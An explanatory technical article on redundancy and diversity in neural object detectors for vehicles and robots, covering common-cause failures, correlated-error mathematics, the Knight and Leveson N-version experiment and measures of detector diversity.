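# Diverse frameworks, models and detection concepts as a defence against common-cause failures in object detection

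## Object detectors, redundancy and shared causes of failure

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that finds objects in an image and marks each one with a box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Driverless cars and farm robots use detectors to notice people in their path, so someone can die if a detector misses them. Engineers in older safety-critical fields such as aviation have long guarded against failing parts by installing two or more that do the same job. Developers can do the same with detectors, but two detectors can miss the same person for the same reason, in which case the second adds expense without making the system safer.

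Diversity, the usual defence against common-cause failures, means building channels that differ from one another. A channel is one complete path from input to detection result. Developers can run the same network in two different software frameworks, use two different networks, or have the networks detect different things. How much protection this gives depends on what the channels still have in common.

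### What a detector puts out, and how it errs

In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras describe a detector as a function that takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box, a category and a confidence score. The score normally runs from 0 to 1, and the program discards detections that score below a threshold the developers choose.

To check the list, testers compare it with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with a drawn one, so testers need a measure of "close enough". The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

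IoU(b₁, b₂) = area(b₁ ∩ b₂) / area(b₁ ∪ b₂)

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a 20-pixel error, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. At the common threshold of 0.5, only the box with the 10-pixel error counts as a correct detection.

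In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) sort the detections by confidence, highest first, and pair each with the real pedestrian whose box it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A detection is a false alarm if its IoU is below 0.5 with every real pedestrian, or if the pedestrian it overlaps already has a match. Any unmatched real pedestrian is a miss. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of real pedestrians.

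A detector also has to get the class right. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart indoors by putting a panel with a printed car in front of it. The panel had a lot of white space around the car, and the detector often labelled the whole thing a "bed". If that is the only output, the detector has both missed a car and raised a false alarm for a bed. Often it also output "car" with lower confidence, so whether the car counts as missed could depend on the confidence threshold.

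A detector's miss rate depends strongly on its threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. ALFNet missed 7.17% of them with no threshold, 43.94% at a threshold of 0.5 and 60.62% at 0.75. At the same settings, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.20%, 8.14% and 10.80%. Whether a channel misses a pedestrian therefore depends on both the network and its threshold, and setting the threshold too high on both channels is one way for them to fail together.

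The usual accuracy score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, testers gradually lower the confidence threshold and average the precision (the share of detections that are correct) over the growing share of real objects found. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Because mAP is calculated from one list of detections at a time, two detectors with equal mAP may miss the same people or entirely different ones.

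When several detectors process one image, a voting rule merges their lists of detections. Casado-García and Heras illustrate this with a picture of a person, a horse and a dog. One detector finds the person and the horse, another the person and the dog, and a third the person, the dog and a region with no identifiable object in it. The merging program groups boxes of the same class with an IoU above 0.5, which gives four groups.

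- The affirmative rule keeps whatever any detector reports, so all four groups survive: the horse that only one detector found, and the false region too.
- The consensus rule keeps what at least half of the detectors report, here the person and the dog.
- The unanimous rule keeps only what all of them report, which leaves the person.

Definitions of the consensus rule differ. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) requires at least half of the detectors to agree, whereas Casado-García and Heras require more than half. The result is the same with three detectors. With two, "at least half" makes consensus equivalent to the affirmative rule, while "more than half" makes it equivalent to the unanimous rule, so anyone comparing published results for pairs has to check which definition the experimenters used.

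### What identical copies catch and what they repeat

Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as providing more than one means for performing a function. The extra means may be an exact copy, which works well against some faults.

Random hardware faults occur when, for example, a chip wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Saxena (2021), in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a talk from the chip maker NVIDIA, divides them into transient, intermittent and permanent faults. According to *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a single flipped bit can remove about 90% of the correct detections in an image or add more than 100 false ones. Most flips do far less damage. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) puts the share that corrupts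 the output at roughly 1 to 3%, because only a flip in the high exponent bits of a stored number changes it drastically.

A second copy of the network on a second processor will almost certainly not suffer the same bit flip at the same moment, so the outputs will disagree and comparing them exposes the fault. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, use identical networks with identical training data only to confirm that the processor did the calculation correctly. Two copies reveal only that something is wrong, and a third is needed to outvote the faulty one. Error-correcting memory is another defence. In the neutron-beam tests that Saxena presents, it reduced silent corruption from transient faults to zero, although it does not catch every permanent fault.

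Electropedia (2015) defines a *systematic fault* as a "fault that appears whenever particular conditions of use are encountered". Such a fault originates in the specification, design, manufacture or similar, and recreating the conditions can reproduce the failure. A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, so two copies that receive the same image return the same boxes, apart from rounding differences, and miss the same people.

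Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, state the general rule that identical software with identical inputs gives no protection against a common-mode software fault. Their examples come from aerospace. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed and the active unit shut itself down, as designed, but the backup had shut down for the same reason a moment before, and the rocket was lost. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew stopped the aircraft with manual brakes about 30 feet before the end of the runway. That software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this type, which suggests that a good service record offers only limited reassurance.

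Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) defines the term as failures of multiple items, otherwise considered independent of one another, that result from a single cause. For detectors, the typical case is two channels missing the same pedestrian because of something they share. Diversity aims to reduce what the channels share, and how much it helps depends on how strongly their errors still correlate.

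### One pedestrian, two channels

Suppose a vehicle has two detection channels, and a child steps out in front of it from between parked cars at dusk, with their legs hidden behind a bumper. What could make both channels miss the child?

Two detection channels that share a definition of the task also share its gaps. For example, whoever defined "pedestrian" may never have settled whether it includes a child on a scooter or a person lying on the road. Ashmore and colleagues make this point about N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification, so adding versions cannot correct a wrong requirement.

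A shared camera can be another common cause of failure, because dirt or glare on its lens degrades the image for every network that uses it. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, notes that a sensor failure could lead all the redundant networks to the same wrong answer, and it found no method in the work it covered for identifying and defending against such failures. A second sensor helps, though perhaps less than expected for its price. Preliminary results in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) indicate that independence between networks cannot be assumed even when they process different sources of data. Those results do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as a camera and a radar.

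Preprocessing is an easily overlooked shared cause of failure. Most detectors work on a reduced image, and shrinking a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width reduces a child's height in the image from 60 pixels to 20. If both channels use the same routine to do this, they both lose the same detail.

Training images are another possible shared cause of failure. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children than for adults in 82% of the methods it compared, including all of the 24 best. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight later detectors on four datasets, and the proportion of children missed exceeded that of adults by 20.14% on average. The 2019 study offers two possible explanations. Street photographs may contain too few children, who are a minority of the population and are in school during working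 hours, or children may be harder to detect because they are smaller and more likely to run and bend down. If the cause is the photographs, a redundant channel trained on different images may well detect a child that the first channel misses, but different images will help less if children are inherently harder to detect.

In tests of eight detectors by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, hiding the joints of a pedestrian's lower body raised miss rates more than hiding the head or upper body. Five of the detectors were designed specifically for pedestrians, and the other three were versions of one general-purpose detector. Occlusion consistently worsened detection, but it affected some detectors much less than others, and Cascade R-CNN least.

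Labels are the boxes that human annotators draw on the training images. If the annotators skipped half-hidden people, both networks learned to skip them. If the test images are labelled the same way, the testers can miss this weakness too. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. That is sensible when annotators have to judge age from a photograph, but a test with such labels would not count the child behind the bumper.

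Few developers train a network from scratch. Most start with pretrained weights, the numbers inside a network that someone has already trained on a large general collection of images, so detectors with different names are often related. Of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN have the same pretrained backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, and three of the others list ResNet50. The experiments in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach* used YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, which all came from one toolbox and were pretrained on the general-purpose dataset COCO and retrained on the driving dataset KITTI.

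By "another model", people usually mean one with a different architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. Architectures can differ by a little or a lot. Nagao and Machida found that detectors within the YOLO family, a popular line of fast detectors, still make correlated errors.

The remaining layers are part of the vehicle's computer. Developers export the trained network to a model file, often in the ONNX format, which many programs can read. If the conversion introduces a mistake, every program that loads the file repeats it. An inference framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, ONNX Runtime or TensorRT, loads the file and computes the outputs, and it has its own bugs. Frameworks use numerical libraries for the most demanding calculations, and two frameworks can depend on the same library. On NVIDIA graphics chips, for example, both PyTorch and TensorFlow use NVIDIA's cuDNN library.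 The processor is the last layer. If both channels run on a single chip, one permanent hardware fault can affect both, which removes most of the protection that identical copies gave against random faults.

### Where the three kinds of diversity act

Each column of the table covers the case where developers change only that one thing. For detection concepts, the case is also limited to two separate networks, since a single network can learn to find both whole persons and body parts.

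| Layer | Different inference frameworks | Different model variants | Different detection concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the task | Shared | Shared | Separated |
| Camera | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Preprocessing | Separable if each channel has its own routine | Separable if the networks need different inputs | Separable if the networks need different inputs |
| Training images | Shared | Separable with another dataset | Often shared, with new labels |
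| Labels | Shared | Separable with another dataset | Separated, though the annotators may be the same |
| Pretrained weights | Shared | Separable with another starting point | Separable with another starting point |
| Architecture | Shared | Separable | Separable |
| Exported model file | Separable with one export per framework | Separated, though the export tool may be the same | Separated, though the export tool may be the same |
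| Inference framework | Separated | Shared | Shared |
| Numerical libraries | Separable if the frameworks use different ones | Shared | Shared |
| Processor | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Using different frameworks only protects against the ordinary software faults in the lower part of the list. A network that cannot detect a child will also miss the child when it runs in TensorRT. Using different model variants can address the part of the list where the weakness in detecting children probably originates, but only if the developers change the training data and the starting weights. A pair such as YOLOv3 and RetinaNet from one toolbox differs in little besides the architecture. Only different detection concepts change the definition of the task. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) shows images in which a person detector missed someone but a body-part detector still found some of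 the person's body parts. This looks like the most promising of the three approaches for detecting a child whose head and shoulders are visible above a bumper.

Using different frameworks, models and detection concepts does not protect against a failure of a shared camera or processor, which requires separate hardware. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot design with this separation. It pairs lidar, a laser range sensor, with stereo cameras, and runs a simple lidar algorithm on a microcontroller while the camera networks run on a computer with a graphics chip. The paper also proposes different networks for the lidar and camera data, with one of them using TensorFlow so that the frameworks differ.

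Two channels that share nothing on this list would still observe the same street. Bloomfield and colleagues review decades of experiments with conventional software and note that independent developers make similar mistakes because some problems are inherently hard. Likewise, a half-hidden child at dusk is hard to detect for any detector that works from camera images.

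## How much a second detector helps when errors are correlated

Suppose each of two channels misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the vehicle brakes if either reports someone. The vehicle then overlooks a pedestrian only when both channels miss the same one. This could happen anywhere from never to once in 100 pedestrians, depending on how much the channels' misses overlap.

### The joint-failure formula

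Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability p × p. With p = 0.01, that is 0.0001, or one in 10,000 pedestrians.

To cover channels that are not independent, let F₁ equal 1 when channel 1 misses a pedestrian and 0 when it does not, and define F₂ in the same way for channel 2. Both have the mean p. Their product is 1 only when both channels miss, so the mean of the product is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

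cov(F₁, F₂) = P(both fail) − p²

The Pearson correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so here the divisor is p(1−p). Solving for the joint failure gives:

P(both fail) = r·p·(1−p) + p²

With p = 0.01, the results are:

| Error correlation r | Both channels miss | Chance that channel 2 misses a pedestrian whom channel 1 has missed |
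|---|---|---|
| 0 | once in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | about once in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | about once in 900 | 11% |
| 0.6 | about once in 166 | 60% |
| 1 | once in 100 | 100% |

Here, even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of joint failures. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for neural networks, since even the most diverse image classifiers in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* had correlations close to that.

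The term p² is the probability that both channels fail by coincidence, and r·p·(1−p) is the added probability of joint failure from correlation. The correlation term is larger once r exceeds p/(1−p), which is almost the same as p for a good detector. Since safety engineers want p to be very small, in practice almost any measurable correlation will contribute more to joint failures than coincidence does.

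However good the detectors are, adding a second one therefore cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/r, which is 1.67 for r = 0.6. Better detectors still help, but less than they would if their errors were independent. If developers cut p from 0.01 to 0.001 and r stays at 0.6, joint failures become ten times rarer, at about once in 1,670 pedestrians. With independent errors, they would become a hundred times rarer, at once in a million.

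### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers argued about whether programs fail independently long before cars used neural networks. Proponents of N-version programming expected separate teams to make different mistakes, so that a vote between their programs would correct most of them. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the idea was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

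Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each passed its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million simulated cases. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

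Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of a million cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

In some pairs, one version failed on every input that the other failed on. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others, so adding version 20 to version 8 would have gained nothing. The correlation r between them is only 0.59, because r can reach 1 only if both channels have the same failure rate. A good detector and a poor one can therefore have a moderate r even when the poor one fails on every input that the good one fails on.

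In some cases, several programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is the vertex. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

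The paper started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual to count as N-version programming. They cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

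In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested this. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. They also noted that a NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 other programs and likewise rejected the assumption that failures are independent.

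The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. It is less clear how strongly failures correlate in large, professionally written programs. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional programmers wrote a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. When the main version's output failed a check, an alternative version took over. This handled 165 of 222 potential failures, and the experimenters attributed part of the shortfall to their recovery mechanism.

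Engineers, particularly in the US, have often cited Knight and Leveson's result as a reason not to use diversity. Procter (2023), in *Is Design Diversity Essential / Effective / Practical for Critical Systems?*, quotes Littlewood and Rushby's verdict that this negative view is "somewhat unfair", and the original counts support them. Averaged over all 351 pairs of the 27 programs, both programs failed in about 13 cases per million. The average single program failed in about 700 per million, and independent pairs would have failed together in about 0.4. A second program therefore helped a great deal on average, though far less than it would have if failures had been independent.

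An average gives little assurance to someone approving a particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three programs with majority voting were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why separately developed versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a mathematical model of the idea that some problems are inherently hard.

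For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs that developers might write to the specification. If a team trained a detector many times by the same method, with new random starting weights each time, θ(x) would be the proportion of the resulting networks that miss the pedestrian in image x.

If the team picks two of these networks at random, they fail independently on any given image, with a joint probability of θ(x)². But a vehicle meets many different images. Writing E for the average over all of them and Var for the variance, the probability that both networks fail is:

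P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is p, the failure probability of a single network, so E[θ]² is the joint failure probability under independence. Var(θ) is never negative, and it is zero only if all images are equally hard, except for a set that the vehicle has zero probability of meeting. Var(θ) replaces r·p·(1−p) in the joint-failure formula.

If one network misses an object, the image is probably a hard one, so the other network is more likely to miss the object too. Keeping two development teams apart does not reduce this correlation, because it comes from the image and how well the training method handles it.

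Consider a made-up vehicle that meets two kinds of difficult scene, each making up 2% of the total. In one kind the pedestrian is in poor light, and in the other a crowd hides part of the body. Nobody is ever missed in the remaining 96%. Two training methods, A and B, produce networks with these miss rates:

| Kind of scene | Share of all scenes | Networks from method A | Networks from method B |
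|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor light | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Crowd | 2% | 10% | 40% |

A network from either method misses 1% of pedestrians overall. Two networks from method A both miss a pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0034 of cases, or about once in 294. This is 34 times as often as if their errors were independent, and the error correlation is 0.33. The errors are correlated, although the team trained the two networks separately, because the same scenes are difficult for both. They share no other fault.

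### Why changing the method beats repeating it

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be small and, unlike a variance, can even be negative. In the example, a network from method A and one from method B both miss a pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0016 of cases, or once in 625. Using two different methods instead of one more than halves the joint failures, although neither network is any better on its own.

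The covariance in this example is still positive, because both methods find the ordinary scenes easy. If it were negative, the pair would do better than independent channels. With the same overall miss rates, this would require each method to miss fewer than about 0.5% of pedestrians in the scenes that the other finds difficult, and nearly 50% in its own difficult scenes. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they describe as rather contrived, so a negative covariance is not a safe assumption when designing a real system.

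The advantage of mixing methods grows with a third channel. If the vehicle brakes when any of three networks reports a pedestrian, three networks from method A all miss someone about once in 770 cases, while two from A and one from B do so once in 2,500. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the general rule that systems in which one working channel is enough should use every available method and repeat each as little as possible. Five channels from three methods, for example, should follow the pattern AABBC rather than AAABC. The rule is not guaranteed to hold for majority voting, where a mix of methods can be worse than a single one.

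The rule also assumes that there is no reason to expect a pair from one method to outperform a pair from another. Suppose method B were worse, missing 30% of pedestrians in poor light and 80% in crowds. The mixed pair would then fail about once in 250 cases, and the team would do better to use method A twice, even though the mixed pair is more diverse.

There is some evidence that different methods lead to different mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Using different languages made the programs more diverse, partly because programmers were more likely to get a "for" loop wrong in C than in Pascal.

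For detectors, training the same architecture again on the same images amounts to repeating method A. New training images or a new detection concept could count as method B if they change which scenes are difficult. Running one trained network in two inference frameworks is less than a repeat of method A, because both runs use the same network.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant hardware rarely estimate r. They use the beta factor, β, which Littlewood defines as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed because of a common cause. For two channels with the same failure probability, the usual calculation treats the remaining failures as independent:

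P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1−β)·p)²

When p is small, β and r have almost the same effect. With p = 0.01, setting either to 0.05 gives a joint failure about once in 1,700 cases. But r is calculated from observed errors, whereas β is often an engineer's judgement about a design that has not yet failed.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, provides a checklist for this judgement. Assessors award points for defences against common causes, such as physical separation of the channels, different technologies, a simple design, trained maintenance staff, and heat and vibration tests. More points mean a lower β, which ranges from 5% down to 0.5% for processing units and from 10% down to 1% for sensors and actuators.

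These figures may be optimistic even for hardware. Littlewood cites a British report from 1981 that estimated β at between 0.07 and 0.4 from the available data. The report also describes a system that works only if at least two of its three components work, and that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands, but with realistic common causes the limit is 5.

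The checklist covers hardware faults, so it can't support an estimate of how often two neural networks will miss the same person. An assessor who assumed a β of 5% for two detectors with an error correlation of 0.6 would expect both to miss one pedestrian in 1,700, but they would actually both miss one in 166. For software, the standard requires an analysis of common causes and defences against the credible ones. But as Ashmore and colleagues point out, it also states that no algorithm for combining such measures will be correct for every application.

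A single β also implies that common failures shrink in proportion as the channels improve. Littlewood doubts this, because the work that makes each channel more reliable may leave the common faults largely untouched. In the study by van der Meulen and Revilla, the benefit of having several versions fell as the individual programs became more reliable, which fits this concern. Something similar could happen with detectors if further training removes the scattered misses first and leaves the pedestrians that are hard for every network to detect. Then p would fall while r rose, so a correlation measured on an early pair of detectors may underestimate the correlation in the improved pair that goes into the vehicle.

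## How diversity between detectors is measured

To find out how often two detectors fail together, testers run both on the same labelled images and record whether each detector found each real object. This sorts the objects into four groups: those found by both detectors, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Testers can calculate the usual measures of diversity from the sizes of these groups alone.

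### Four measures from one table

Suppose two channels process images of 1,000 pedestrians. Each misses 100 of them, and 40 of those are the same people.

| | Channel 2 detects | Channel 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 detects | a = 840 | b = 60 |
| Channel 1 misses | c = 60 | d = 40 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compare ten measures for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a class. Three of the simplest, with n for the total of 1,000, are:

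- The double-fault rate is the share of pedestrians that both channels miss: d / n = 0.04.
- Disagreement is the share that exactly one channel misses: (b + c) / n = 0.12.
- The Q-statistic is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) = 30,000 / 37,200 = 0.81. It is about 0 for independent channels, positive if they tend to miss the same people and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

Good channels agree most of the time by coincidence, because both detect most people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), an older statistic for agreement between human raters, to the question of whether each answer was right. Two independent channels that each detect 90% of pedestrians would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The channels in the table agree on 88%, and κ divides the excess by the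 largest excess possible:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If both channels have the same miss rate, as here, κ equals the error correlation r. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can then be read as the share of outcomes one channel copies from the other. Here, the channels behave as if channel 2 copied a third of its outcomes from channel 1 and produced the rest independently.

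The measures can rank the same pairs differently. In a second example pair, channel 1 again misses 100 people and channel 2 misses only 40, all of whom channel 1 also misses.

| | Overlapping misses | Nested misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by channel 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by channel 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Missed by both | 40 | 40 |
| Double-fault rate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Disagreement | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Q-statistic | 0.81 | 1 |
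| κ | 0.33 | 0.55 |

If the vehicle brakes whenever either channel reports someone, the two pairs are equally safe, and their double-fault rates are the same. But in the nested pair channel 1 contributes nothing, like version 20 beside version 8 in the Knight and Leveson experiment. This is visible in Q, which reaches 1. Neither κ nor r can reach 1 when the miss rates differ, and the maximum κ here is 0.55. A low κ may therefore reflect a gap in quality instead of diverse errors, as Klein and colleagues point out.

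Disagreement, Q and κ also stay the same when successes and failures are swapped. If the overlapping pair missed 840 people together and detected 40 together, these three measures would not change, but the double-fault rate would rise to 0.84. Kuncheva and Whitaker give a similar warning for majority voting. The vote of three classifiers is always right if two are always right and one is always wrong, and always wrong if those numbers are reversed. A measure based on how the votes split gives both teams the maximum diversity.

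They also built 14,700 teams of three classifiers for diagnosing breast tumours and compared each team's diversity with its improvement over its best member. None of the correlations exceeded 0.5 in size, which is too weak to help in choosing a team. These weak correlations are a good reason not to maximise diversity for its own sake. They matter less for the double-fault rate when a vehicle brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian, because the rate is then exactly the share of pedestrians the system misses.

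### Which errors count as the same error

A classifier gives one answer per image, so testers can mark each image right or wrong. A street scene may contain twenty objects, and few detectors get all twenty right. If testers count the whole image as a failure because a channel missed one distant car, two channels will seem to fail together even when they miss different cars. Testers therefore have to count failures by object, which requires matching each channel's boxes to the objects in the scene.

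The safest way is to match each channel's boxes to the hand-drawn boxes, never directly to the other channel's. Suppose that, for the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian in the earlier IoU example, channel 1 draws its box 10 pixels too far to the left and channel 2 draws one 10 pixels too far to the right. Each has an IoU of 0.6 with the hand-drawn box, so both are correct at a threshold of 0.5. But their IoU with each other is only 0.33, so matching them directly would count them as detections of two different people.

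Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, match detections through the drawn boxes and sort the objects into the four groups of the table. They then label each miss by its likely cause, such as a wrong class, a badly placed box or no box at all. When they compared two versions of one detector on everyday photographs, the version with the lower overall score found some objects that the better one missed. A single detector run on clean and noisy copies of the same photographs also found some objects only in the noisy copies. Because a little noise can produce such differences within one network, a few objects found by only one channel are weak evidence that the channels work differently.

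The number of joint failures depends on the IoU threshold as well as the detectors. Suppose channel 1 finds nobody and channel 2 draws a box 20 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, both channels count as missing the pedestrian, but at 0.3 only channel 1 does. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of detecting people on farms, suggests that 0.3 may be enough for noticing that a person is present, while a robot that interacts with people may need 0.7. For an emergency stop, a threshold of 0.5 could therefore overstate how often both channels fail.

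A badly placed box also counts twice, as a miss and as a false alarm. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) separates false alarms near a real person from "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian and more likely to disrupt driving. It also separates clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, roughly the paper's calculated stopping distance for a car at 30 km/h, from those further away. Testers could calculate any of the four measures for the nearby group alone, where a joint miss is most dangerous.

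False alarms are harder to compare across channels because they have no annotated box to match. Theodoridis and colleagues leave them out for this reason, saying that a direct match between two models is "not well-defined". Q and κ pose a further problem because both need the number of cases in which both channels were right, and nobody can count all the empty places where two detectors correctly reported nothing.

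Dividing the errors that both channels make by the errors that at least one makes, d / (b + c + d), avoids that count. This ratio is 25% for the overlapping pair above and 40% for the nested one. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses it for language models, calls it "error Jaccard", and also reports how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. This matters for detectors too, because a program that compares two channels will raise no alarm if both label a car "bed".

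### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida propose two measures that count misses and false alarms together. These measures extend those in Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), which score whole images.

For an image x, let O(x) be the set of all real objects plus every false alarm from any of the models. Let IoE(x), the intersection of errors, be the items in O(x) that every model gets wrong, and UoE(x), the union of errors, those that at least one model gets wrong. With bars for the number of items in a set, the coverage of errors and the certainty of accurate prediction are:

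Cov_OD = 1 − average over all images of |IoE(x)| / |O(x)|

Cer_OD = 1 − average over all images of |UoE(x)| / |O(x)|

An image with no objects and no false alarms adds zero to both averages, so it counts as perfect.

The paper illustrates this with an image of a person, a bike and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. Both detectors are wrong about one of the three objects, the dog, so Cov_OD is 2/3. For two objects, the bike and the dog, at least one detector is wrong, so Cer_OD is 1/3. The older measures for whole images are both 0, because neither detector gets the entire image right.

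For two models, 1 − Cov_OD is a double-fault rate averaged over images, and the gap between Cov_OD and Cer_OD is the disagreement. This gap also limits how much the choice of voting rule can affect reliability. Nagao and Machida argue that the combined system's reliability must lie between Cer_OD and Cov_OD, since no vote can recover something that every model got wrong or lose something that every model got right.

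### Seven detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida tested the measures in CARLA, a driving simulator that draws the true bounding boxes automatically. A simulated car drove through CARLA's Town03, and each of the car's five front cameras recorded 2,000 images. The seven models were YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. Nagao and Machida evaluated all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three on the images from the centre camera, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

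The table shows five of the pairs. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The mean of Cov_OD and Cer_OD is the average accuracy of the two models, because the number of errors both models make plus the number at least one makes equals the sum of their separate error counts. The share of errors in common is (1 − Cov_OD) / (1 − Cer_OD), the same ratio as the error Jaccard.

| Pair | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Average accuracy | Errors in common |
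|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.804 | 22% |
| RT-DETR, SSD | 0.910 | 0.675 | 0.793 | 28% |
| RetinaNet, FCOS | 0.913 | 0.749 | 0.831 | 35% |
| SSD, YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 53% |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.812 | 63% |

FCOS and SSD have the highest Cov_OD of all 21 pairs and the smallest share of errors in common. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n have the largest share of errors in common. The two pairs have almost the same average accuracy, so FCOS and SSD have higher coverage because they make their errors on different objects.

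The paper concludes that models with different architectures cover each other's errors better. That holds for most of the pairs, but SSD is also in the pair with the lowest Cov_OD, even though its partner, YOLOv5n, comes from a different family. A developer therefore has to measure each pair instead of relying on architecture names.

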